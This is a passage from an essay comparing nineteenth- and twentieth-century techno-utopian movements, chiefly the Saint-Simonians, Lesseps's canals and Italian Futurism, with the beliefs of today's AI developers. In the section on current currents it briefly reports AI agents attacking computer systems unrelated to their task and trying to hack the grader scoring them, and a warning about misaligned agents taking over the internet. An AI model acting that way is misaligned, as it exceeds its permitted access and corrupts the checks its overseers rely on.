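# Past techno-utopian movements and the ideology of AI development

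## What is being compared, and how history can inform the comparison

A techno-utopian movement is an organised group that sees a technology, or technical experts, as the main route to a far better society. Five such movements, spread over two centuries, left enough of a record to study. In France, the followers of the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon expected canals and railways to unite the world's peoples. Italian Futurists glorified speed and machines. The Technocracy movement in North America wanted engineers to run the economy. American atomic enthusiasts after 1945 looked forward to almost free energy, and the internet libertarians of the 1990s thought computer networks would put people beyond the reach of governments.

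People who build artificial intelligence now make promises of comparable size. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in November 2026 of "death becoming a choice", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). Days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, told prospective shareholders that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

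Some of the same people also warn of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out the hope of curing most major diseases within five to ten years, but argued that companies must slow down because a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. On a podcast in December 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted nanobots and a space elevator, but also asked for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. He found that conclusion hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" (quoted in Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). How much danger will people accept to reach a future they believe in, and does the belief make them accept more? The older movements are the main place to look for an answer that does not depend on what AI executives say about themselves.

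### Ideology, determinism and risk tolerance

An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world works and should work that guides action and justifies who holds power. The term is neutral here, and an ideology may be true. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews *More Everything Forever*, a book in which the science writer Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation". This is the belief that people need only align AI with human interests and avert the apocalypse, and technology will take care of the rest. It guides action by giving believers a goal to work on. It also justifies who holds power because, as Farrell points out, it allows companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to claim that they are bringing about the good future and preventing the bad one.

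Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, came close to this view when he wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, but he said in the same passage that people could still change the risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and rejected the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. So he was something like a determinist about the arrival of the technology and the opposite about its consequences. Someone who holds this combination of views can be very careful about how to build AI and still give little weight to not building it, which in Amodei's view would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian states.

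Risk tolerance is the chance and size of harm that a person or organisation will accept for an expected benefit, including harm to others. According to TechSpot, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, claimed in October 2026 that many AI researchers had taken up smoking because they were sure that AI would cure cancer, and called this a "mass psychosis". The story is second-hand, and Sankar told it mockingly. If it is true, it shows how a confident forecast can make people more willing to accept a present danger. Unlike smokers, who bear most of the danger themselves, a company that trains a system it may be unable to control places most of the risk on strangers.

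### Movements, optimists and salesmen

Many people expect good things from a technology without belonging to a movement. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave a lung drug it had created with generative AI to the first patient in a new trial, and Sanders reports a plan to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. The people running the trial hope for one result, by a rough date, in a society otherwise much like today's, whereas a techno-utopian expects the technology to change society.

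The historian Howard Segal used a stricter test in *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), selecting twenty-five American writers, active between 1883 and 1933, who each presented technology as the means to an ideal society and supplied a blueprint of it. Segal observed that they wrote books but founded no communities, because serious utopians no longer believed that small model settlements could reform the country. Under the definition used here, they produced a literature but were not a movement, because a movement also needs members and some attempt to carry out its programme.

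Marketing can look just as visionary. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors carried visitors over Futurama, a 35,000-square-foot handmade model of America in 1960. It showed experimental farms, clusters of skyscrapers and aircraft on rooftop landing pads. General Motors didn't ask visitors to join anything. According to Big Think, the important part for the company was the multilane highways crowded with cars.

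The two are harder to separate when the person selling believes his own claims. Amodei promised an "age of miracles" in a video that Anthropic made to sell its shares, and medical experts told him that long trials ruled out complete cures within ten years, according to TechSpot. Yet he had published similar forecasts in 2024, when Anthropic was still far from a stock-market listing, although private companies also seek investors. In that essay, he said he had avoided talking much about AI's benefits partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. The share sale cannot explain where his belief came from, though it may well explain why he voiced it so loudly that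 month.

### When institutions adopt a vision

A vision matters most once institutions spend money or pass laws because of it. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and technology, coined the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for such visions in 2009. They applied it to nations, whose shared pictures of the future shape the science they fund and are reshaped by the results. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect to reach through science and technology and which in turn support both. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) reviews 306 articles that use the concept and notes that the new definition extended it to companies, social movements and professional societies. Energy is the most common subject in those articles, and nuclear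 power is the most common kind of energy.

The definition excludes an inventor's private dream, as well as a popular novel that no ministry or company ever acts on. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, also distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas, which are more explicit and more tied to a single issue. Governments use imagined futures to justify investment, and the advances that follow make those governments look like responsible stewards of the public good.

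In a similar way, an idea about AI from science fiction may have shaped U.S. export controls. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had proposed that AI systems smarter than people would improve themselves in a loop and transform human life very quickly, an event he called the Singularity. Farrell reports that prominent officials in the Biden administration expected something loosely like it soon, and that this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced AI chips. His evidence includes off-the-record conversations, so readers cannot check all of it.

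The concept cannot show whether a vision is correct. It also has a built-in bias because official texts favour the imagination of elites, as Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society acknowledges in its advice on method. Leaders of past movements left manifestos and speeches, far more than survives from the labourers who dug their canals.

### The currents around AI today

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human minds and bodies. It gained an institutional base in the 1990s at the University of Southern California, where Max More and two other doctoral students in philosophy started a newsletter, an email list and an annual conference, according to the university's glossary *Silicon Valley-isms*. Their libertarian branch of transhumanism is called Extropianism. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought related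 ideas to a wide public with a book that predicted the Singularity within a few decades. Brockman's remark about death expresses a transhumanist view, whether or not he would call himself a transhumanist.

Accelerationists want to speed up technological and economic change and remove restraints on it. USC links the view to the philosopher Nick Land and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and lists extreme deregulation and self-governing "startup cities" among its aims. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and favours building AI as fast as possible with few legal limits. Defensive accelerationism is a rival version based on a different interpretation of the same principles. The label is now used so loosely that Altman has claimed it while asking governments for a way to slow development.

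Before effective altruism turned to AI, its founders tried to measure how much good charities do, and they found that mosquito nets could save more lives than grander and more expensive schemes. Some of its leading philosophers then began to count future people equally with the living, a position called longtermism. USC cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹³ potential human lives, or 10²⁹ if simulated people count. Even a tiny change in the chance of human extinction, multiplied by a figure that large, outweighs almost any present good. In Farrell's account, the prominent longtermists Toby Ord and Will MacAskill therefore regard climate change as a minor matter compared with AI.

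The worry about AI catastrophe developed partly among these longtermists and partly among the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known members, began as an optimist about controlling machines smarter than people and became steadily more pessimistic. For years the case for worrying rested mainly on thought experiments, but by 2026 incidents also supported it. Amodei cites a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. A person can take such an incident seriously and still reject the older community. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained of "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and of people who had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

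These currents overlap and conflict. Yudkowsky wants perfect health and immortality as much as any transhumanist, but expects extinction if AI development goes wrong. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the leading AI chips, pleaded for a more grounded discussion of the dangers (Tangermann, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030*). *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) rejects both the promise and the alarm, arguing that they draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the industry, treat seven of the currents as a single bundle called TESCREAL.

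Many people who work on AI hold none of these views. In June 2025 Farrell wrote that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, doubted that current methods would soon produce a self-improving AI able to match people at nearly all mental work. AI now does a growing part of the work of building its successors, which has weakened the case for their doubt. But their doubt is still evidence that researchers could spend careers on this technology without sharing these views.

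### Five questions for every case

A fair comparison puts the same questions to each movement.

1. What did its members believe? This covers the society they promised and the technology that was to deliver it.
2. How did they argue for it? Some relied on forecasts, others on moral arithmetic. Many presented their future as inevitable, a habit that Bunk's *The First Futurists and the World They Built* traces from Saint-Simon to Silicon Valley. The philosopher Hannah Arendt had an answer to that: a prediction describes what will probably happen if people do not act.
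3. Where did the movement go politically? Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the leader of the Italian Futurists, moved from the worship of machines to co-writing one of the first Fascist manifestos in 1919, as Literary Hub's *Dark Futures* recounts. Other admirers of machines ended up elsewhere.
4. What risks did its members accept, and who bore them?
5. Who gained?

Evidence for the last two usually has to come from outside the movement. When New York held another World's Fair in 1964, the Brooklyn branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, proposed to block the roads to it with stalled cars. Its flier contrasted the discrimination Black Americans faced with "the fantasy world of progress and abundance" in the official pavilions. How We Get To Next's *A Visual History of the Future* reproduces the passage.

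### Descent, borrowing and resemblance

A past movement can bear on AI through direct descent, when the same people or texts carry over from one to the other. Farrell claims descent when he writes that rationalists and longtermists who believed the Singularity was near founded OpenAI and persuaded rich backers to fund it. A historian can test such a claim against dates, membership lists and letters. Even if the claim is true, it proves only that a founder knew an idea, not that the idea motivated him.

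Borrowing is a looser connection, in which a later writer quotes an earlier one with no continuous line of people between them. Amodei's January 2026 essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". He took from it both his title and the picture of AI as a dangerous stage through which a species must pass. Andreessen likewise reworked lines from the Futurists in his 2023 Techno-Optimist Manifesto. Because writers choose whom to borrow from, a quotation is good evidence of what the later writer admires but little evidence that the earlier movement caused anything.

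Some comparisons rest only on resemblance, with no known historical link. Farrell compares AI leaders to Renaissance alchemists, who won the support of the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II for their search for the Philosopher's Stone. The stone was supposed to transmute substances, heal diseases and prolong life, and Amodei expects AI to transform materials science, cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. The resemblance is close, but it is weak evidence. The wish for wealth and immortality is common enough to arise independently in two places. A writer with five centuries to search can find a precedent for nearly anything, and failed prophets make a better story than successful ones. Most importantly, a similarity between two sets of hopes doesn't show whether the technology works. The alchemists never made gold, but AI models already do much of what their builders said they would.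 Farrell himself notes that Becker's book is about the idea of AI and contains little about the working technology.

A resemblance is more useful when it comes with a mechanism. Farrell also recalls the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work hard and so build up the capital that the modern economy needed. Farrell suggests that the hope of eternal life may similarly have helped fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative, though he adds, "Perhaps not". Unlike the alchemy comparison, this one could be proved wrong, because one can ask whether belief brought a canal company or an AI company money and people that the prospect of profit would not have attracted. If the same mechanism appears in both, the lack of contact between them strengthens the comparison, because neither can have copied it from the other.

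## The Saint-Simonians and the canals at Suez and Panama, 1825 to 1889

Henri de Saint-Simon died in May 1825, and hardly anyone in Paris noticed. He was an impoverished count who had served in the American Revolution and speculated in property, and he left a mass of unfinished writing. His followers turned it into a doctrine and then founded a church on it. After the church broke up, several of them ran railways and banks and advised Napoleon III. The Saint-Simonians had wanted a canal at Suez, but the diplomat who built it, Ferdinand de Lesseps, did not belong to their movement. Thousands of workers died on his next canal, at Panama, and the company digging it went bankrupt.

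### Producers and idlers

Saint-Simon divided society into people who produce and people who live off them. In an 1819 parable, which La Vie des idées (2013) counts among his few well-known texts, he imagined France losing its fifty best physicists, fifty best bankers, two hundred best farmers and the leaders of dozens of other trades. He argued that this would cripple the country. If the royal family, the ministers and the richest landowners died instead, France would grieve but could easily replace them.

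Brick (2011), in *The Proffered Pen*, explains that Saint-Simon also counted soldiers, officials and lawyers among the idlers. He thought they lived by dominating others, and he hoped to redirect their drive to dominate towards nature. "Administration" would then replace government. Everyone would hold a rank matching his talents, and nobody would resent orders because the ranking would be visibly fair.

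Saint-Simon kept changing his mind about who should lead society. In 1803, in *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries*, he proposed a public subscription in memory of Isaac Newton, with each subscriber nominating three mathematicians, three physicists, three chemists and so on. Later he planned an economic parliament with chambers for invention, examination and execution, and put bankers in charge of the last, according to an essay in Anarchy Is Order's *Henri de Saint-Simon Reader*. By the end of his life he wanted artists to set society's goals, scientists to work out the means and industrialists to carry them out, all with a religious duty to improve the lot of the poorest and most numerous class.

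Saint-Simon's followers developed his ideas into an economic programme. They wanted to abolish inheritance and make a central bank the sole heir to all productive property. The bank would lend through regional branches and specialised banks for each industry. Factory owners would become managers, running their factories without owning them, much as a colonel commands a barracks and its soldiers. With so much capital in one place, the bank could pay for canals and railways on a scale nobody had attempted. These would give work to the poor and bring peace by linking nations through trade.

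Michel Chevalier, a young mining engineer who edited the movement's newspaper, *Le Globe*, proposed the largest version of this plan in 1832. His "Mediterranean System" called for more than 60,000 kilometres of railway, linked to rivers, canals and shipping lines, from northern Europe to North Africa and the Middle East. Drolet (2018), in *Michel Chevalier*, quotes his forecast that the sea would become "the matrimonial bed of the East and the West". He expected trade to make people richer, wealth to end ignorance, and contact to reduce prejudice. The argument has an obvious gap, because railways can also carry troops.

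### Enfantin's church

Prosper Enfantin and Saint-Amand Bazard led the Saint-Simonian movement after 1825 and recruited heavily among graduates of the École polytechnique, France's elite engineering school. Enfantin had studied there himself but had to leave because his family ran out of money. Antoine Picon, in *Industrie et régénération sociale*, counted about 130 members and sympathisers among some 3,500 graduates. That is under four per cent, but many of the 130 worked in the state's mining and public-works corps, the two most prestigious careers open to a graduate.

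Many of these men were bored. The mining corps had posted one of them, Jean Reynaud, to Corsica, where there was almost nothing to mine, and he called his duties completely illusory. The doctrine offered him a central part in history. It also presented progress as a law as necessary as the laws of nature, which appealed to people trained in mathematics. Another member, Transon, later admitted that they must have enjoyed this "algebra applied to history."

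Estimates of the movement's size depend on who counts as a member. Picon writes of several hundred followers on the eve of the 1830 revolution, and Brick of tens of thousands at the peak between 1829 and 1832. In November 1831 Bazard left the movement over Enfantin's ideas about marriage and free love. Enfantin took his closest disciples to a retreat at Ménilmontant, outside Paris. According to Bidoun's *Free Love, Funny Costumes and a Canal at Suez*, they wore long blue coats there that buttoned at the back, so that nobody could dress without another disciple's help.

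The government worried more about unrest than about the Saint-Simonians' costumes. Silk workers in Lyon had revolted in 1831, and many people blamed Saint-Simonian preaching. In August 1832 a Paris court convicted Enfantin, Chevalier and others of offending public morality. Drolet gives their sentence as a year in prison, and Bidoun as six months.

After his release in 1833, Enfantin led a party to Egypt to look for a female messiah and persuade the viceroy, Mehmet Ali, to let them dig a canal at Suez. Mehmet Ali set them to work on a dam across the Nile instead. Several of the party died there, and Enfantin went home in 1836. So far the believers had borne much of the risk themselves.

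### From the poorest class to the Second Empire

The French state took most of the engineers back. In 1834 the head of the public-works corps wrote that the corps had rehired several of them and had no reason to regret it. Some later built France's first railways, including the line from Paris to Saint-Germain. Enfantin joined the board of the Paris–Lyon railway. Paulin Talabot, another graduate of the École polytechnique, ran the company that extended the line to Marseille.

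The brothers Émile and Isaac Pereire came closest to putting the movement's ideas about credit into practice. They had written for its newspapers but left Enfantin's circle before the trial. In November 1852 they founded the Crédit Mobilier, a bank with a capital of 60 million francs. It sold its own shares and bonds to the public and put the money into railways in France, Austria and Spain, and into gas, shipping and the rebuilding of Paris. It gathered scattered savings and directed them to large works, as the bank in the Saint-Simonian doctrine was meant to, but it belonged to private shareholders, who kept the profits. It failed in 1867, after the brothers tied up too much of its money in property they couldn't sell. By then bankers elsewhere in Europe had copied it.

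Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte overthrew the Second Republic in a coup in December 1851 and made himself Emperor Napoleon III a year later. Chevalier supported the coup, sat on the new regime's Council of State and negotiated the 1860 trade treaty with Britain. Brick quotes a contemporary who called the emperor "a Saint-Simonian on horseback".

Drolet traces this turn to the idea of capacity. The Saint-Simonians wanted to reward people according to their abilities, which they took to be unequal. That was a good argument against the aristocracy, but it also justified denying workers the vote. Chevalier applied the same reasoning abroad. In an 1844 book on Panama he argued that peoples who failed to use their resources forfeited them under a divine "law of confiscation", and in 1862 he supported the French invasion of Mexico. But he also warned that unregulated competition would create an "industrial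 feudal" class, and in 1870 he was the only senator to vote against war with Prussia.

The historian Georg Iggers later called the Saint-Simonians theorists of the totalitarian state, and Hannah Arendt compared Enfantin's plans for art to Nazi propaganda. Picon objects that the Saint-Simonians hoped to free people, and that the parliaments they despised represented little more than property owners. Bazard also rejected any use of force. The charge of totalitarianism therefore seems too strong, but the movement's contempt for parliament made it easy for its members to accept an emperor who built railways.

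Ordinary business also weakened the movement's commitment to the poor. An engineer named Faveaux told *Le Globe* that he tried to practise Saint-Simonian virtues towards his 200 workers. He wrote that it pained him to scold them into earning a meagre wage, but the job and the budget forced him to. The financiers of the Second Empire worked under the same pressure with far larger sums. The movement's lasting results were mostly physical: the railways, the dams on the Nile and the rebuilding of Paris, which drew partly on its proposals, according to Harvard GSD's *Les Saint-Simoniens*.

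### Suez, and what Lesseps took from Enfantin

Lesseps was a French consul in Egypt when Enfantin's party arrived in 1833. He came to know them but never joined. In 1846 Enfantin founded a society to study the canal, and its survey the next year showed that the Red Sea and the Mediterranean are at the same level, which many experts had denied. In *Histoire du Canal de Suez*, a lecture of April 1870, Lesseps credited the group with both the survey and the discovery. He added that they had wanted a canal fed by the Nile, whereas he cut directly from sea to sea. The lecture contradicts Bidoun's claim that Lesseps never publicly acknowledged his debt to the group, whose calculations Bidoun says he used.

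At least one person, the Austrian engineer Alois Negrelli, worked on both projects. He had belonged to Enfantin's society and later sat on Lesseps's commission of experts. Relations between the Saint-Simonians and Lesseps were still poor, and Taboulet's *Aux origines du canal de Suez* (1968) treats them as a conflict. According to Traces de France (2017), no Saint-Simonian received an invitation to the canal's opening in November 1869, five years after Enfantin's death. Lesseps borrowed from the Saint-Simonians and shared their faith that canals spread civilisation, but he was not one of them and promised no new social order.

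Lesseps owed the Suez concession to his friendship with Said, the future viceroy of Egypt. As a boy, Said had escaped his father's strict diet at Lesseps's house, where the servants secretly fed him macaroni. Soon after coming to power in 1854, Said granted Lesseps the right to build the canal. Lesseps then proceeded carefully. He recruited engineers from across Europe, had the ground tested every 150 to 200 metres and waited until 1858 to ask the public for money.

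By Lesseps's count, French investors took 220,000 shares in the Suez company, worth 110 million francs. Some of them cared little about trade or universal peace. One man asked to invest in "the railway on the island of Sweden". When the clerk corrected him on every point, he replied that he didn't mind, so long as it was against the English. Lesseps told the story to show French patriotism, and it suggests that rivalry with England attracted money that neither belief nor the prospect of profit would have.

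Conscripts did much of the early digging. Said had promised 20,000 men, and until 1864 the Egyptian state sent peasants to the works in monthly gangs of about that size. Lesseps told his Paris audience only that Said had begged in 1861 to be released from the promise. After the next viceroy, Ismail, withdrew the conscripts, Napoleon III arbitrated the dispute and ordered Egypt to pay the French company 84 million francs, including 38 million for the lost labour. Nobody knows how many workers died. President Gamal Abdel Nasser claimed 120,000 in 1956, but the company's medical reports imply a far lower figure.

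Steam dredgers replaced the conscripts. Lesseps reported that sixty dredgers could remove up to two million cubic metres a month. He also falsely told his audience that the engineers' estimate had not been exceeded "by a centime". The estimate was 200 million francs, and the canal cost between 430 and 450 million.

The canal succeeded as a shipping route. By Lesseps's figures, nine ships passed through in December 1869 and 52 in March 1870. By the early 1880s, more than 3,000 used it each year. It shortened the voyage from London to Bombay by four to five thousand miles. British shipowners gained most from the route, and shareholders who kept their shares did very well, but Egypt did not. Ismail, deep in debt, sold the country's shares to Britain in 1875 for about £4 million, and British troops occupied Egypt in 1882.

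### The decision at Panama

In the same 1870 lecture, Lesseps predicted that every plan for a Panama canal with locks would fail. He argued that a busy canal might one day have to pass 100 ships a day, and that a lock holding each ship for half an hour could not pass that many. A hundred ships a day was about sixty times the traffic he had just reported at Suez. But he also scolded American planners for drawing lines on maps without surveys, and told them to study the ground for years before raising money, as he had done.

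Nine years later, in May 1879, he ignored his own advice. He gathered about 135 delegates in Paris, and in two weeks they settled on a sea-level canal across Panama, which Lucien Wyse and Armand Reclus had proposed after incomplete surveys. An American expedition had already surveyed a route with locks in 1875. Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, a chief engineer in the French public-works corps, proposed damming the Chagres River to form a lake and using locks to lift ships to it. His plan received almost no attention, according to Linda Hall Library's *A Sea Level Canal*.

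Accounts differ on whether 74 or 98 delegates voted for the winning scheme, but they agree that eight voted against it. By the lower count, only 19 of those in favour were engineers. Godin de Lépinay, one of the eight opponents, explained that he did not want needless deaths on his conscience.

The diggers at Suez had cut through flat desert, but those at Panama would have to cut through mountains and across the path of a river that flooded every rainy season. Lesseps took a technical commission to the isthmus in early 1880, but it stayed only a few weeks. It raised the estimated digging from about 46 million cubic metres to 75 million, yet lowered the estimated cost from the congress's 1,070 million francs to 843 million. Lesseps then cut the cost estimate to 658 million on his own authority.

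After Suez, Lesseps trusted his own judgement over that of experts, who had wrongly insisted that the Mediterranean and the Red Sea stood at different levels and that sand would fill the channel. Two weeks before the opening, his engineers found a ridge of hard rock in the channel and blasted it away in time. The night before, a frigate ran aground and blocked the canal, but he refused to change the programme, and crews freed the ship minutes before the fleet arrived. He treated this narrow escape as proof of good judgement, telling his audience, "Logically I was wrong, but the facts proved that I was right." The success of the dredgers also encouraged him to expect that new machines would solve whatever problems he met. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have since based a general theory of technological overconfidence on his career.

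Investors had a similar reason to trust Lesseps, since Suez shares issued at 500 francs were selling for well over 1,000 by 1880. That December, about 100,000 people subscribed for shares in the Panama company, most of them for five or fewer. The company had also paid newspapers for favourable coverage. These buyers knew that Lesseps had succeeded at Suez, but they had no way to judge how difficult the Chagres River would make the work in Panama.

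### Deaths, losses and the American canal

Digging in Panama began in 1881, and yellow fever and malaria soon spread through the camps. No one yet knew that mosquitoes carried both diseases. Hospital staff stood the legs of beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes bred in the bowls, according to The Roots of Progress' *The 13th labor of Hercules*. The engineer Douglas Galton had already warned, when the scheme was discussed in Britain, that digging in the tropics caused deadly epidemics, as the builders of the Panama railway had learned in the 1850s.

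The company's hospitals recorded between five and six thousand deaths, but many sick labourers never reached a hospital, partly because contractors had to pay for their care. William Gorgas, the American army doctor who later ran the canal's health service, estimated the total at about 22,000. The Roots of Progress, drawing on David McCullough's history *The Path Between the Seas*, gives the toll as "tens of thousands". Most of the workers came from Jamaica and other Caribbean islands. Managers and their families were also at risk, and Jules Dingler, the chief engineer, lost his wife, son and daughter.

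By 1888 Lesseps's Panama company had spent about 1.4 billion francs, more than twice his estimate, and the canal was far from finished. Parliament allowed the company to raise more money through a lottery loan, but too few people bought the bonds, and in February 1889 a court put it into liquidation. The usual estimate is that 800,000 French savers lost money.

In 1892 the antisemitic newspaper *La Libre Parole* revealed that the Panama canal company had bribed politicians to approve its lottery loan, and used the story to attack Jewish financiers. About a hundred legislators came under suspicion. The courts convicted only one politician, the former public-works minister Charles Baïhaut, who had confessed. In 1893 judges sentenced Lesseps, then 87, and his son Charles to five years for fraud, but a higher court ruled that the prosecution had come too late. The bribes had let the company keep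 raising money from savers after its own engineers had reason to doubt the plan.

The United States took over the works in 1904. Gorgas drained swamps and spread oil on standing water to kill mosquito larvae, which sharply reduced both diseases, although about 5,600 workers still died. The American canal opened in August 1914. It cost about $375 million, compared with about $287 million for the French attempt. Its locks raise ships 85 feet to a lake behind a dam on the Chagres, much as Godin de Lépinay had proposed.

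The choice of a sea-level canal was less foolish than The Roots of Progress suggests when it blames the French disaster on "sentiment and blind faith". In 1906, after the French failure, most of the experts on President Theodore Roosevelt's advisory board still recommended a sea-level canal, and Congress chose locks against their advice. Lesseps made a worse mistake after 1879, when he kept the design despite floods, landslides and rising estimates. He accepted locks only in late 1887, and by then the company could no longer raise the money to build them.

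## Italian Futurism and its alliance with Fascism, 1909 to 1944

Unlike Lesseps, who accepted deaths on his canals as regrettable, the Italian Futurists admired danger for its own sake. They were mostly poets, painters, composers and architects, and they made art about machines before they tried to change how Italy was governed. Their founder, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, launched the movement in February 1909 by publishing a manifesto on the front page of the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro*.

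### Speed, youth and the love of danger

*The Futurist Manifesto* (Marinetti, 1909) opens with a car crash. After talking all night, Marinetti and his friends race through the streets until he drives into a ditch because two cyclists are in his way. He climbs out joyful and covered in factory mud, then dictates eleven points to the world.

In the best-known point of his 1909 manifesto, Marinetti declared that speed was a new kind of beauty and that a racing car was more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, the ancient Greek statue in the Louvre. He wanted poets to sing of arsenals, railway stations and aeroplanes. He also wanted to glorify war, militarism and "contempt for woman", and to demolish museums and libraries. He called museums cemeteries and would tolerate one visit a year, as people visit their dead. He complained that Italy had become a second-hand market run by professors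 and tourist guides. Marinetti, who was 32, claimed that no Futurist was yet thirty and said that younger men should throw them all away at forty.

In the manifesto, Marinetti described a temperament whose first element was "the love of danger". He included no plan for society, whereas the Saint-Simonians had designed a central bank and a railway network.

Valuing danger in itself differs from accepting it for the sake of a goal. Lesseps would gladly have dug at Panama without yellow fever, and anyone who thinks as he did has a reason to look for safer methods and to stop if the harm becomes too great. Someone who values danger in itself sees a safer method as a loss and does not count reports of harm against the plan. In 1914 Marinetti had the chance to show that his praise of danger was more than a poet's provocation.

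### The campaign for war and its cost

Marinetti had been trying for years to combine nationalism with the revolutionary left. In 1910 he lectured in Milan on the necessity and beauty of violence to an audience of mostly anarchists and radical trade unionists. *Rome is Burning* (Sweat, 2018) reports that they liked his talk of destruction but shouted him down when he praised the nation. In 1913 he wrote that the word "Italy" should count for more than the word "freedom". He would allow every freedom except the freedom to be a coward, a pacifist or anti-Italian.

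Italy stayed neutral when the First World War began, and the Futurists campaigned for the country to fight on France's side. *Futurism and the Birth of Fascism* (Donátková, 2020) describes their methods. During a Puccini opera in Milan in September 1914, Marinetti unfurled an Italian flag from one gallery while the painter Carlo Carrà tore up the Austrian colours in another. The next day they burned an Austrian flag and spent several days in prison. Giacomo Balla, another painter, designed "anti-neutral" clothes in the national colours. At a demonstration in Rome in April 1915, police arrested Marinetti and Benito Mussolini, whom the Socialist Party had expelled for supporting the war.

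The campaign probably made little difference to the decision. The government had already signed a treaty with the Allies on 26 April in return for promises of territory, and Donátková considers the violent demonstrations of May essentially unnecessary. Futurists in Florence had complained the previous December that the protests in Milan were small and unimportant, and three of them left the movement in February. The campaign's more lasting result for Marinetti was his acquaintance with Mussolini.

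The Futurists took the risk they had praised. In July 1915 Marinetti rode through Milan among 600 volunteer soldiers on bicycles, as The Conversation's *How the Italian avant-garde survived the trenches of World War I* recounts. The painters Umberto Boccioni, Luigi Russolo and Mario Sironi and the architect Antonio Sant'Elia rode with him. Boccioni died in 1916 after falling off a horse in training, and Sant'Elia died in battle the same year. Marinetti was wounded in 1917, in an offensive in which Italy lost 160,000 men. Much of the fighting took place in remote mountains with few of the machines he loved, and *Futurist mountains* describes his attempts to "futurise" the Alpine landscape in his writing.

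Marinetti returned to the front after he recovered and was commanding a company by the end of the war, according to *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti in the Great War*, published by Fantastic Writers and the Great War. Donátková writes that he was the only Futurist artist whose belief in the glory of war never wavered. When he staged a large exhibition in spring 1919, he left out work by dead artists to show that the movement had survived.

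The Futurists had volunteered, but most Italians had not wanted the war. Some 600,000 Italian soldiers died in it, most of them conscripts.

### From the Futurist party to the Fasci

In February 1918 Marinetti published the programme of a Futurist Political Party. Much of it could have come from the left, including an eight-hour day, equal pay for women, pensions, easy divorce and land for returning soldiers. It also called for a smaller army once Austria-Hungary was beaten. Other parts were peculiar to the Futurists, who wanted to expel the Pope from Italy and replace the Senate with an assembly of people under thirty. Industrialists, farmers, engineers and shopkeepers would sit in the remaining chamber, and if that chamber failed, twenty elected technicians would govern instead.

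Marinetti found allies among the Arditi, the army's former assault troops, many of whom struggled to return to civilian life. Mussolini also wanted their support, and the two men began to work together. In December 1918, Marinetti wrote of Mussolini in his diary, "I sense the reactionary in the making," and added that Mussolini could not take his eyes off his expensive raincoat. Marinetti joined him anyway because Mussolini had influence.

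On 23 March 1919 Mussolini founded the Fasci di Combattimento, or combat leagues, in Milan, and Marinetti joined the central committee. The programme that Marinetti and the trade unionist Alceste de Ambris wrote that June called for votes for women, a minimum wage, a heavy tax on capital and the confiscation of Church property. This programme was well to the left of what Fascism became, but the first Fascists were already violent. In April, Futurists and Arditi had set fire to the Milan offices of the Socialist newspaper *Avanti!*.

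In the November 1919 election, the Fascists won 4,657 of about 270,000 votes in Milan, under two per cent, while the Socialists won half. The police arrested Marinetti and Mussolini two days later, and Marinetti spent 21 days in prison. He left the Fasci on 29 May 1920 because they would not oppose the monarchy and the Church. His own party collapsed the same year. Some of its supporters stayed with the Fascists and others joined the Socialists.

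### The return, and who used whom

Accounts differ on when Marinetti returned to Fascism. Donátková dates his return to Mussolini's appointment as prime minister in October 1922. The historian Selena Daly told The Conversation that the Futurists were closely aligned with the regime after 1924. He seems to have returned gradually, since Sweat quotes a 1923 statement in which he praised Mussolini's "marvelous Futurist temperament".

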